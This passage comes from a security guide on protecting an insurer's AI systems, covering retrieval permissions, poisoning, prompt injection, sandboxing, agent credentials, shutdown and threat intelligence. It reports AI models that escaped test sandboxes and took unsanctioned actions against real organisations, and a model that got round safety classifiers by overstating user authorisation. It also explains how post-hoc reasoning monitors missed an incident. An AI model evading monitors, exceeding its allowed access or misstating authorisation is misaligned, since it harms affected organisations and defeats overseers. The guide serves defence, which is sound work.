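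Hashes and signatures show that data has not changed since someone approved it, but not that it was harmless when approved. A malicious model file signed by its own publisher will still pass a signature check.

### Keeping access rights in retrieval

Controlling access to stored training data is mostly ordinary security work: encrypting the data, limiting who can change it, and running the most sensitive processing on isolated machines. Access is harder to control in retrieval because it copies the documents, and the copies can lose the access rights set on the originals.

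To prepare documents for retrieval, a program cuts each file into fragments, typically a few paragraphs long. A model turns each fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program stores the fragments and their embeddings in a search index. When someone asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding too, finds the fragments with the closest embeddings and gives their text to the language model.

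Files lose their access rights when they are copied into the index. The copying program often uses an account that can read every folder, and the index stores text without the list of people allowed to see it. A claims handler could ask about back injuries and receive part of a colleague's medical file because it was the closest match. This can happen without a break-in, because the restrictions on the original file don't apply to the index.

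Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a remedy from a customer project. (SharePoint is Microsoft's document storage system, and RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.) Applied to the insurer, it works like this:

1. An administrator lets the copying program read only the approved sites.
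2. For each document, the program works out who may read it, including through groups and inherited folder permissions.
3. It stores that list with every fragment. It uses permanent account identifiers, because names and email addresses change.
4. When a handler asks a question, the application passes the handler's identity and groups, taken from the login, to the search service.
5. The service returns only fragments that the handler may read, and the model never receives the rest.

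The search service must filter results by the user's permissions before sending them to the application. If the application does the filtering, restricted data has already leaked into it and perhaps into its logs. Telling the model to keep secrets is weaker still, since a prompt injection can override the instruction. An AI-based filter should not replace fixed permissions either. The one in *ARBITER* (2025), which was designed to supplement them, decided access with 85% accuracy, so about one decision in seven was wrong.

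The other common design is a separate index for each group of users. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the trade-off between this and a single shared index. A shared index saves storage, but if filtering comes after the search, much of the computation is wasted on fragments the user cannot see, and the search can miss relevant fragments that the user is allowed to see. Separate indexes avoid this but store a fragment five times if five groups may read it. The insurer might reasonably keep medical reports in their own index and filter everything else in a shared one.

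Even a well-designed filter has gaps. The index holds only the permissions it last copied, so a handler who loses access to a file at noon can still get its contents until the next update. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the search service supports at most 1,000 permission entries for each SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that. The filter also reproduces mistakes in the original permissions. A salary list that everyone could open but nobody knew about becomes easy to find once an assistant searches for it. It is worth correcting permissions on sensitive folders before indexing them, and redacting personal details that the assistant does not need.

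The rules can also fail because of a bug. In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat processed emails that customers had labelled confidential, despite policies that should have stopped it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces this to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. A simple safeguard is to plant a harmless test document in a restricted folder and query the AI system about it every day from an account without access. For real queries, *AGL-1* (2026) proposes logging who asked, what they asked, which document versions the search considered, and why it allowed or refused each one.

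The insurer must also control who can add documents to the index. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with just five planted documents per target question. Letters from claimants should therefore never enter the index of policy documents. The assistant can read a letter as part of the open claim without treating it as a source on what the policy covers.

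### Telling drift from an attack

Models become less accurate as the world changes. If cars become more expensive to repair, a fraud model trained on old claims will start to flag honest ones. To detect such changes, staff compare recent inputs with the training data. Suppose windscreen claims made up 12% of the training data and 15% of the latest 2,000 claims. In a sample of that size, chance typically moves the share by about 0.7 percentage points, so a three-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. The change may still be harmless, so staff should also check whether the model's decisions have become less accurate.

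As a rule of thumb, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but it would be wrong to rely on this rule alone.

 

The agencies' first example of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, is an abrupt change. An attacker could also poison the data slowly, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger, as in the 250-document study.

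The provenance ledger is a better guide to why accuracy has dropped. If the drop comes a day after the ledger records a supplier changing its units, the explanation is probably innocent. If the data changed and the ledger has no entry for it, the security team should investigate before anyone retrains the model. Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for drift, but it can also let poisoned data into the model, so new data needs the same approval as the original set.

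### Deleting every copy

The ninth step in the joint guidance is to erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them. Wiping a drive does not help when a customer asks the insurer to delete one medical report from a system still in use, and by then the report may exist in several forms.

| Copy | What to do | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text fragments | Delete every fragment that carries the document's identifier | Older versions, backups and separate indexes for other groups |
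| Embeddings | Delete them with the fragments | Index software that hides deleted entries and removes them only later |
| Caches | Clear saved search results and answers that used the document | Caches that belong to a supplier or search engine |
| Logs | Remove or mask the quoted text, and keep the identifier and time | Copies sent to monitoring tools |
| Agent memory | Delete notes and summaries based on the document | Facts that the agent has restated in its own words |
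| Training data | Remove the record from the dataset | Models already trained on it |

Embeddings belong on the list because they are not anonymous, and someone with access to them can often reconstruct much of the original text. Deleting data from logs can remove evidence that investigators need. Deletion is also difficult in the ledger, because its entries are meant to be permanent, so the ledger should hold identifiers and hashes, and the documents should be stored elsewhere.

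All of this depends on identifiers that follow a document into each copy. If the program that splits files into fragments does not record the source of each one, staff can only search for likely phrases, and may miss some fragments. Agent memory has the same weakness. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests a filter that keeps revoked facts from reaching an agent, but the filter can work only if the memory store marks those facts as revoked.

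Deleting a record from a training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which is affordable for a small fraud-detection model but extremely expensive for a large language model. Organisations that expect deletion requests therefore have a good reason to keep personal records out of training and make them available through retrieval instead.

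Some copies are outside the organisation's control. The security company Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve material from more than 20,000 once-public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because the search engine Bing had kept cached copies. Lasso also found over 300 exposed keys and other secrets. Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January 2025, although TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that it had rated the issue as low severity. An owner in that position should replace any exposed keys at once, because a key deleted from a repository still works for anyone who has a copy.

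### Does controlling data make a model safe?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that data governance does not address the main source of cyber risk from AI. Developers can remove malware and stolen passwords from the training data, but a model that reasons well and writes code can work out new attacks. An agent can also look up whatever the developers removed. The defender also has to filter out everything harmful, while an attacker can fail many times and still profit.

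Experiments support part of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards could withstand, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering can therefore be more effective than the objection suggests, at least for specialised facts. Skill at finding software flaws is probably harder to withhold, because it comes from general programming ability. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, as Zhuo and colleagues would expect.

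The objection is about people using a model's abilities to harm others. Most of the measures above are meant instead to stop people from reading or altering the organisation's own data. They do not depend on limiting what the model knows or can do. A model that can write excellent malware still cannot reveal a medical report that the search service never gave it, and a signature check catches a tampered dataset regardless of what a model trained on it could do. An insurer that buys its language model has little influence over the model's general abilities but a great deal over which files the model can read.

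The point about agents looking things up does apply to the insurer, however, if its claims assistant can browse the web. The assistant would then read pages that nobody has approved, and any of them may contain false facts or hidden instructions. The insurer therefore has to control sources while the system runs, for instance by keeping a list of permitted sites. Even a permitted site can contain a planted comment, so an assistant that reads outside pages should have as little access as possible to confidential files and to tools that could send them elsewhere.

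## Restricting access to models, applications and agents

Even if the insurer approves its data carefully, an attack will eventually get through, for example using a stolen key or a letter with a hidden instruction. Access controls limit the damage. The table lists these controls in roughly the order an outside attack would meet them. Most are older than AI, and all are easy to write into a policy and then neglect, so the last column may be the most useful for judging a programme.

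| Control | What it does | What it costs | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and file checks | Keep out compromised models, plug-ins and services | Days or weeks of delay for each new tool | Nobody can name a supplier the organisation turned down |
| Network isolation | Limits which machines a system can reach | Engineers' time; updates that fail until someone opens a route | The only evidence is a diagram, and nobody has tried to connect from inside |
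| Authentication | Makes people and software prove who they are | Extra login steps; work to give each program its own identity | Several programs use the same account |
| Least privilege | Gives each identity only the access its task needs | Frequent small requests for access | Permissions grow but never shrink |
| Tool limits | Restrict what an agent can do, and for how much money | A less useful agent | The limit is a sentence in the prompt |
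| Human approval | Makes a person confirm risky actions | Staff time and slower work | Approvers take two seconds and never refuse |
| Logging | Records what people and software did | Storage, and one more store of confidential text | Nobody remembers acting on an alert |
| Shutdown | Stops a system and cuts off its access | Lost work during drills | Nobody has timed it |

### Checking suppliers and model files

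A supplier check should establish what an attacker could do to the organisation after taking over the supplier. The company that supplies the claims assistant's language model receives every letter the assistant reads. A plug-in maker may receive less data but can change its code quickly. The insurer should ask each supplier what data and credentials it holds, how quickly it reports a breach, and whether it gives notice before changing a model. Suppliers are used to answering questionnaires, so it is worth asking those with the most access for evidence too, such as an outside tester's report.

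Downloaded models also need a technical check. Some file formats can hold program code that runs when someone loads the model. Others, such as safetensors, hold only the weights and a short description of them. An adapter can refuse files that may contain code, or convert them on an isolated machine. It should also scan the file, record its hash, and check the software libraries the model needs for known vulnerabilities. Chang and colleagues group model scanning, dependency analysis and provenance tracking as supply-chain defences. None of these reliably finds a backdoor in the weights, so the remaining controls have to allow for a model that misbehaves.

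### Isolation, and four tests that were not isolated

An isolated machine can reach only the other machines it needs. The strict way to do this is to block all outgoing traffic and then open named routes. The claims assistant needs one route to the insurer's claims systems and another to the supplier's model service. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that is not yet known to be trustworthy.

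AI developers use sandboxes to test how well a new model can hack. The model gets a fictional company network and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers switch off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the safety of the test depends heavily on the sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such tests. One outside partner had built all the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

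Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The earliest dates from January 2026, but Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), acknowledges that checking the internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of that disclosure had not detected anything either.

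The first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 test runs and found three, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident came to light in August, while staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity.

What failed was verification as much as isolation. Two companies believed a statement about the network, and the prompts repeated it to the models. An attempt to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

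- block internet access by default, allowing only the connection to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox
- verify the configuration before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox
- confirm that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task look for other routes
- state the scope in the prompt, and phrase limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") instead of descriptions ("you have no internet access"), which a misconfiguration can make false
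- monitor each run live and end any that leaves its scope

The changes had a cost. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones.

The sandbox's share of the blame is open to argument. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September after finding that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supplier problem, since one partner built every environment. Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed sandbox would have prevented all four incidents. That seems right, but a better-behaved model would have provided a second line of defence.

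Testing for open connections is not enough, because some systems are given internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 such access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A system that needs the internet therefore needs a list of permitted destinations and a person or automated control to stop it if it takes unsanctioned actions.

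The insurer can apply the same lesson with a small program on the assistant's machine that tries to reach an outside address every night and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

### Giving software its own identity

Staff should log in with a second factor that a fake website cannot capture, such as a hardware key. Software needs a different method, because a program cannot tap a key and may make thousands of requests an hour. Software's accounts and credentials are called non-human identities. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites estimates that they outnumber human identities in companies by more than 80 to 1, and in some cases by 144 to 1. The ratio depends on what is counted, but a security team cannot manage that many from memory.

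An agent should get its identity when it gets its inventory entry, so that each identity has a named owner. The identity alone should open nothing. At the insurer, access could work like this:

1. A handler opens a claim, and the application around the model asks the company's identity service for a credential.
2. The identity service checks that this handler may see this claim.
3. It issues a credential that names the assistant, the handler, the claim and the permitted operations, and that expires after 15 minutes.
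4. The application attaches the credential to each request. The model never sees it, so no hidden instruction can make the model reveal it.
5. The claims database checks the credential each time and refuses anything outside its scope.

Under what Kurtz and Krawiecka call just-in-time access, an agent has access only while it has a task. The aim is "zero standing privilege", meaning that an idle agent has no access for an attacker to steal. The drawback is that all agents now depend on the identity service and stop if it fails.

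Some credentials have to last longer. The supplier of the insurer's language model issues a key that works until someone cancels it, and the insurer replaces this key every 90 days, a practice called rotation. Someone who steals the key on a random day can use it for 45 days on average if nobody notices, so rotation is a much weaker protection than a 15-minute expiry. Staff can also easily install a new key without cancelling the old one, perhaps because they forget or because they fear that some overlooked program still uses it, which leaves both keys working. The last step of a rotation should be to test that the old key no longer works.

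Revocation, which cancels a credential before it expires, needs a similar test. To save time, some services verify a credential's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. These services may accept a revoked credential until it expires, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

Shared accounts undermine access controls. Suppose the claims assistant, a reporting tool and an old backup script all log in as "claims-service", and at 2 a.m. that account reads 3,000 files. The log records only the account, so an investigator cannot tell which program read the files. The security team also cannot revoke the credential without stopping all three programs, so it will probably hesitate to do so.

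If the assistant inherits a handler's login, the log records its actions as hers. She may take the blame for something a hidden instruction caused, or blame the assistant for something she did herself. The assistant can also open everything she can, including her email. When she leaves, the insurer must either close her account, which stops the assistant working, or keep a former employee's account active. If the credential instead names both the agent and the person, each log entry shows which program acted and for whom.

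When an agent hands work to other agents, each of them should also receive its own credential, with narrower permissions than the calling agent's. If they all share one credential, their actions again appear in the log as those of a single actor.

### Cutting an agent's permissions to its task

The inventory entry for the claims assistant describes the access the insurer intended it to have. Suppose a check of the actual account finds that it has a senior handler's permissions. The developers had copied them to get a trial version working quickly, and nobody removed them.

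| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim files | Read and change all 400,000 | Read the open claim |
| Medical reports | Read all | None |
| Policy documents | Read and edit | Read |
| Payments | Create and send, up to £20,000 | Create a draft, up to £5,000 |
| Email | Send to any address | Save a draft reply in the claim file |
| Internet | Any site | The model supplier's service only |
| Credential | Shared password with no expiry | The assistant's own, for one claim and 15 minutes |

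Before the change, a single letter with a hidden instruction could have led the assistant to send out thousands of files and pay a stranger £20,000. The model is no harder to fool now, but the same letter can instead lead to a misleading summary, a bad draft reply and a false draft payment of up to £5,000.

With the new version, the insurer loses the ability to detect when two claims include the same repair invoice, because the assistant can access only one claim at a time. If that comparison is valuable, a separate fraud model can make it, with read access to invoices and no ability to pay or send anything. Restoring the assistant's wider access would be less work, but this is how agents tend to accumulate permissions. One remedy is to compare permissions with logs every three months and remove any the agent has not used.

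Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that every step an agent takes may be within its permissions while the steps together add up to something nobody approved. An assistant allowed to draft a £5,000 payment may be able to draft forty of them. Limits therefore need to cover totals as well as single actions, for instance by allowing only one draft per claim per day. The payment system, rather than the prompt, has to enforce these limits.

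### Why filters cannot stop prompt injection

Many products offer to keep hidden instructions away from the model. Using them would be simpler than restricting the model's permissions, but they can only reduce the risk, as David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The post calls the common comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous, because SQL injection can be fully prevented. Developers can send a visitor's input to a database separately from the commands, so the database never executes it. A language model receives instructions and letters through the same channel. Putting markers around the letter or training the model to give the operator priority makes an attack less likely to succeed, but does not rule it out.

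A filter that looks for suspicious phrases fails because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. A second model can act as the filter, but a small one can miss an instruction disguised as a puzzle or a role-play, which the larger model behind it will decode and follow, according to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*. A filter as capable as the main model slows down every request and adds to its cost. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on agents built from 19 models, found that safety classifiers designed for conversation transferred poorly to instructions planted in an agent's surroundings. Stronger warnings in the agent's own instructions were the most effective single defence it tested, though their effect on the agent's usefulness varied by model.

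Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The Decoder later reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

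However, such figures depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results for two settings, coding and browsing. In coding, detectors inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Browsing uses these detectors and a second check on the agent's actions.

| Setting | Model | Successful attacks without safeguards | With safeguards |
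|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Browsing | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The coding and browsing results cannot be fairly compared. In the coding test, an automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 tries at each, conditions that Anthropic considers far more favourable to the attacker than real ones. The browsing attacks came from tests against an older model, and the attacker had 10 tries. Still, the same model can seem to resist nearly all attacks in one test and almost none in another, so a buyer should ask who attacked it, how many times, and whether the attacker could adapt. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks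 with Agent Swarms* that more capable automated attackers still succeed against models that public tests had rated as robust.

The card also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. In this coding test, a separate filter for cyber misuse rerouted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An organisation that tests only the model named in its contract may miss weaknesses in the model that handles rerouted requests.

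A low success rate also offers less protection when an attacker can make many attempts. If each malicious letter has a 0.5% chance of working, and the chances are independent, an attacker who sends 200 letters succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since an instruction that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. OpenAI, too, has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C advises organisations to treat it as a permanent risk, and to consider whether a language model suits the job if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

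### Removing one of three conditions

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the injection works.

| Condition removed | What changes | What the insurer loses | What can still go wrong |
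|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads only policy documents and staff notes | Summaries of claimants' letters, its main use | An insider plants an instruction |
| Private data | It summarises letters without seeing the claim file | Handlers compare each letter with the file themselves | A false summary |
| A way to send data out | It saves drafts and cannot send, browse or load anything from outside | Replies wait for a handler | A false draft, or a handler who sends a draft without reading it |

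The last option suits the insurer best, but it takes some care because data can leave by routes other than email. For example, if the assistant's answers can display an image from any web address, the request for that image can carry data to whoever owns the address. Web searches, links and shared calendars can also carry data out.

The rule covers only theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete records or draft a false payment, so it also needs the tool limits.

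David C prefers a stricter principle, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level while it processes text from that person. After reading a claimant's letter, the assistant could do only what the claimant could do, such as check the progress of that one claim. The Record notes that such a rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

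A compromise is to split the job between two copies of the model. The first reads the letter, with no access to anything else, and fills in fixed fields such as the date, the amount and the vehicle's registration. Ordinary software checks that the date field contains a date and the amount field a number. The second copy can see the claim file but receives only the fields from the letter. This works only if the fields are narrow, because a field for "other comments" would carry the hidden instruction to the second copy. The insurer would still need a person to read letters whose content does not fit the fields.

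Coding agents are harder to restrict because they often need outside documentation, private code and a network connection together. For such cases, Willison (2026) passes on advice to restrict outgoing traffic, monitor the agent, and keep home directories, login keys and cloud credentials out of its reach.

### Approval, logs and shutdown

Organisations usually require human approval for actions that are useful but too risky to automate, but this works badly at high volume. A handler who sees 200 draft payments a day, nearly all of them correct, will soon approve them without checking. The insurer could give routine drafts a light check and reserve close attention for those with a few warning signs, such as a new bank account or an amount that differs from the repair invoice. The screen should show those facts straight from the database rather than the assistant's explanation, which the attacker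 may have influenced.

The payment system should refuse any payment without a recorded approval, regardless of the model's output. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The insurer can test the approval step by adding a few false drafts each month, without warning the handlers, and counting how many they stop.

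Logs should record the model's full input and output, each tool call, and the identity behind it. David C suggests watching failed calls in particular, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the claims assistant normally requests one claim at a time and the database rejects forty of its requests in an hour, someone should investigate before a request succeeds.

Basing alarms on an agent's actions is safer than relying on its own account of them. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Those that review the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident because, based on that reasoning, they treated the environment as a simulation.

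Shutting an agent down takes more than closing its window, because it may have scheduled jobs, or helpers that it started earlier. The person on duty should be able to:

1. revoke its credentials, including the supplier's key
2. block its network routes, in case some service still accepts an old credential
3. stop its running and scheduled jobs, and any agents it started
4. copy its logs and memory before anyone restarts it
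5. hand its work to people

Whether staff are willing to shut down an AI assistant often depends on what happens to its work afterwards. If switching it off leaves 3,000 letters unread on a Monday morning, whoever is on duty will look for reasons to wait. A partial shutdown, which removes the assistant's access to tools but keeps its summaries, makes the decision easier. In a drill, the time that matters is from the shutdown order to the assistant's last successful request.

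### Protecting a developer's weights

None of these controls apply to a stolen copy of a model's weights, because the developer cannot filter, log or shut down a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Theft is most serious for laboratories whose models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but an organisation that adapts an existing model may also have a fine-tuned version worth guarding.

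RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines each level by the attackers that level should stop, and gives rough sizes for those attackers' operations.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
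| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND recommends that developers keep copies of the model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and harden the software through which staff use the model. Researchers can then run experiments without being able to copy the weights. Developers also need a programme against insider threats, because an engineer who takes a bribe already has authorised access.

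Model weights are large, so capping outgoing traffic from the machines that store them can slow theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days if the developer capped traffic at 10 megabits per second. That gives the security team time to notice. A cap only works on machines that have little reason to send data out, so it is harder to apply where the model serves millions of customers.

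Laboratories have made different commitments under their own policies, which they can revise. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, links RAND's levels to a model's abilities and recommends stricter levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic activated a stricter security standard in May 2025 that is close to RAND's level 3. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

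Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, which few companies would do voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the company's means of blocking harmful actions by its own models, which work inside the company as agents and could in principle steal the weights.

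The August account does not tie these measures to a RAND security level, so outsiders cannot tell from it which attackers the measures would stop. They could judge this better if they knew how many people and programs can read the weights today compared with a year ago, and how far hired attackers got in their last attempt to remove a file as large as the weights.

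## Gathering intelligence on attacks against AI systems

Every control costs money or slows somebody down, so the insurer's security team has to decide which attacks to prepare for first. Threat intelligence should inform that choice. At a small company, one person may spend a couple of hours a week on it, mostly reading warnings from suppliers and government agencies, while a large laboratory may need a team.

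### The working cycle

Analysts usually work in a cycle. At the insurer, it could run like this:

1. Set questions. The CISO and the owners of the AI systems tell the analyst what they have to decide in the coming months.
2. Collect. The analyst picks sources for each question, including the insurer's own logs.
3. Analyse. She judges whether a report is credible, checks the inventory to see whether the insurer has the system concerned, and works out what an attacker could do to it.
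4. Distribute. The engineer who runs the file scanner gets a list of hashes. The head of motor claims gets half a page in plain English.
5. Act. Each recipient changes something, or records a reason for leaving it alone.
6. Review. Every few months they check which reports led to a decision, drop the sources that never do, and rewrite the questions.

An analyst needs to know what questions she is trying to answer before her organisation buys a feed of new warnings and indicators. Without those questions, she cannot tell which of the day's 500 items matter, and she ends up forwarding all of them or none.

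A question is worth asking if somebody will act differently depending on the answer. Three examples for the insurer:

- Has anyone used a document from the public to make an AI assistant misuse a payment tool, and at which step could the victim have stopped it? The answer determines which limits to test first.
- Does any new warning concern a model, dataset, plug-in or supplier in our inventory? If so, the security team may have to take a system out of service that day.
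- Do the criminals who target insurers use AI to move through a network once they are inside? If they do, the night shift may need authority to shut systems down without waking a manager.

The analyst can partly automate the work of answering the question about warnings and check the results every morning. The payment question takes a few days of reading each quarter. She may never find a firm answer about the criminals, and her report should state how confident she is and why. She also has to check whether her sources are independent, because five news stories may all repeat one researcher's post.

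### What the public sources contain

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. In both, a tactic is what the attacker wants at one stage, such as credentials or a lasting foothold, and a technique is a way of getting it. Each technique has an identifier, so analysts at different companies can tell when they mean the same method. ATLAS also contains case studies and mitigations for particular techniques.

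The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). The addition is lateral movement, in which an attacker goes from one compromised system to others. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a security vendor's guide updated in August, lists 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives the same total of 178 entries, along with 68 case studies and 37 mitigations.

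Much of the new material in MITRE ATLAS covers agents and language models. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes updates monthly. This growth reflects how much researchers are documenting and is a poor measure of how often attacks occur.

ATLAS covers attack methods. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed two other public databases in March 2026. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open-source collection of specific weaknesses in models and data, and the AI Incident Database records harms and near-harms involving AI. AI laboratories also publish reports on people who misuse their models. One of the most detailed is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic staff, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026).

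| Source | What it records | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attack methods | 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 68 case studies (mid-2026) | No count of how often attackers use each method |
| AVID | Weaknesses in models and data | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports (March 2026) | Too small to search for a particular product |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms | 1,366 incidents, 5,499 reports (March 2026) | Mixes attacks with accidents; many details missing |
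| Laboratories' threat reports | Misuse of one company's models | 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis | Mostly attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI |

AVID is the weakest of these for daily security work. All 40 vulnerabilities date from 2022 and 2023, and only two of the ten reports date from 2025. It also covers problems outside security, such as bias and poor performance. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID report on a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" differently depending on the country named at the end. A company that uses the model to sort customer reviews should know about this bias, but it is not an attack that a security team could stop.

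The AI Incident Database is far larger. Its cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Nearly every entry lists a title, a date, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The fields that would help analysts most, such as the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure, are optional. Contributors often leave them blank, so analysts have to read the entries instead of filtering them. The number of reports is also a misleading measure of danger, because each incident has about four reports on average.

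Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed. ATLAS is the better starting point for the insurer's payment question. The incident database is more useful for persuading a board, because it records what happened to real people and companies.

Analysts also need the ordinary vulnerability catalogues. Flaws in a model have no widely accepted equivalent of CVE identifiers or CVSS severity scores, but flaws in the software around it do get CVE identifiers. Analysts can rank those software flaws with EPSS, which estimates the probability of exploitation, and KEV, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

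### How strong the evidence is for each technique

In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity field to ATLAS, which records the level of evidence behind each technique:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a test or demonstration against a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 data includes ratings for techniques used in the early, information-gathering stage of an attack. Searching conference papers for details of a target's AI is rated Feasible. Searching preprint repositories, where researchers post papers before peer review, is rated Demonstrated. Acquiring public models, data and software to prepare an attack is rated Realized. Analysts should look up the specific entry, because a sub-technique can have a lower rating than its parent technique. For example, acquiring datasets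 is a sub-technique of acquiring public models, data and software, but is only rated Demonstrated.

Published research on attacking AI is plentiful and alarming, and a team that gives every paper equal weight will spend its budget on attacks that only academics have tried. The maturity field in ATLAS helps teams avoid this, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that separates emerging threats from mature ones. A reasonable default is to defend first against Realized techniques that could work on the organisation's own systems, then test whether Demonstrated techniques would work on them. Feasible techniques can usually wait for the next review.

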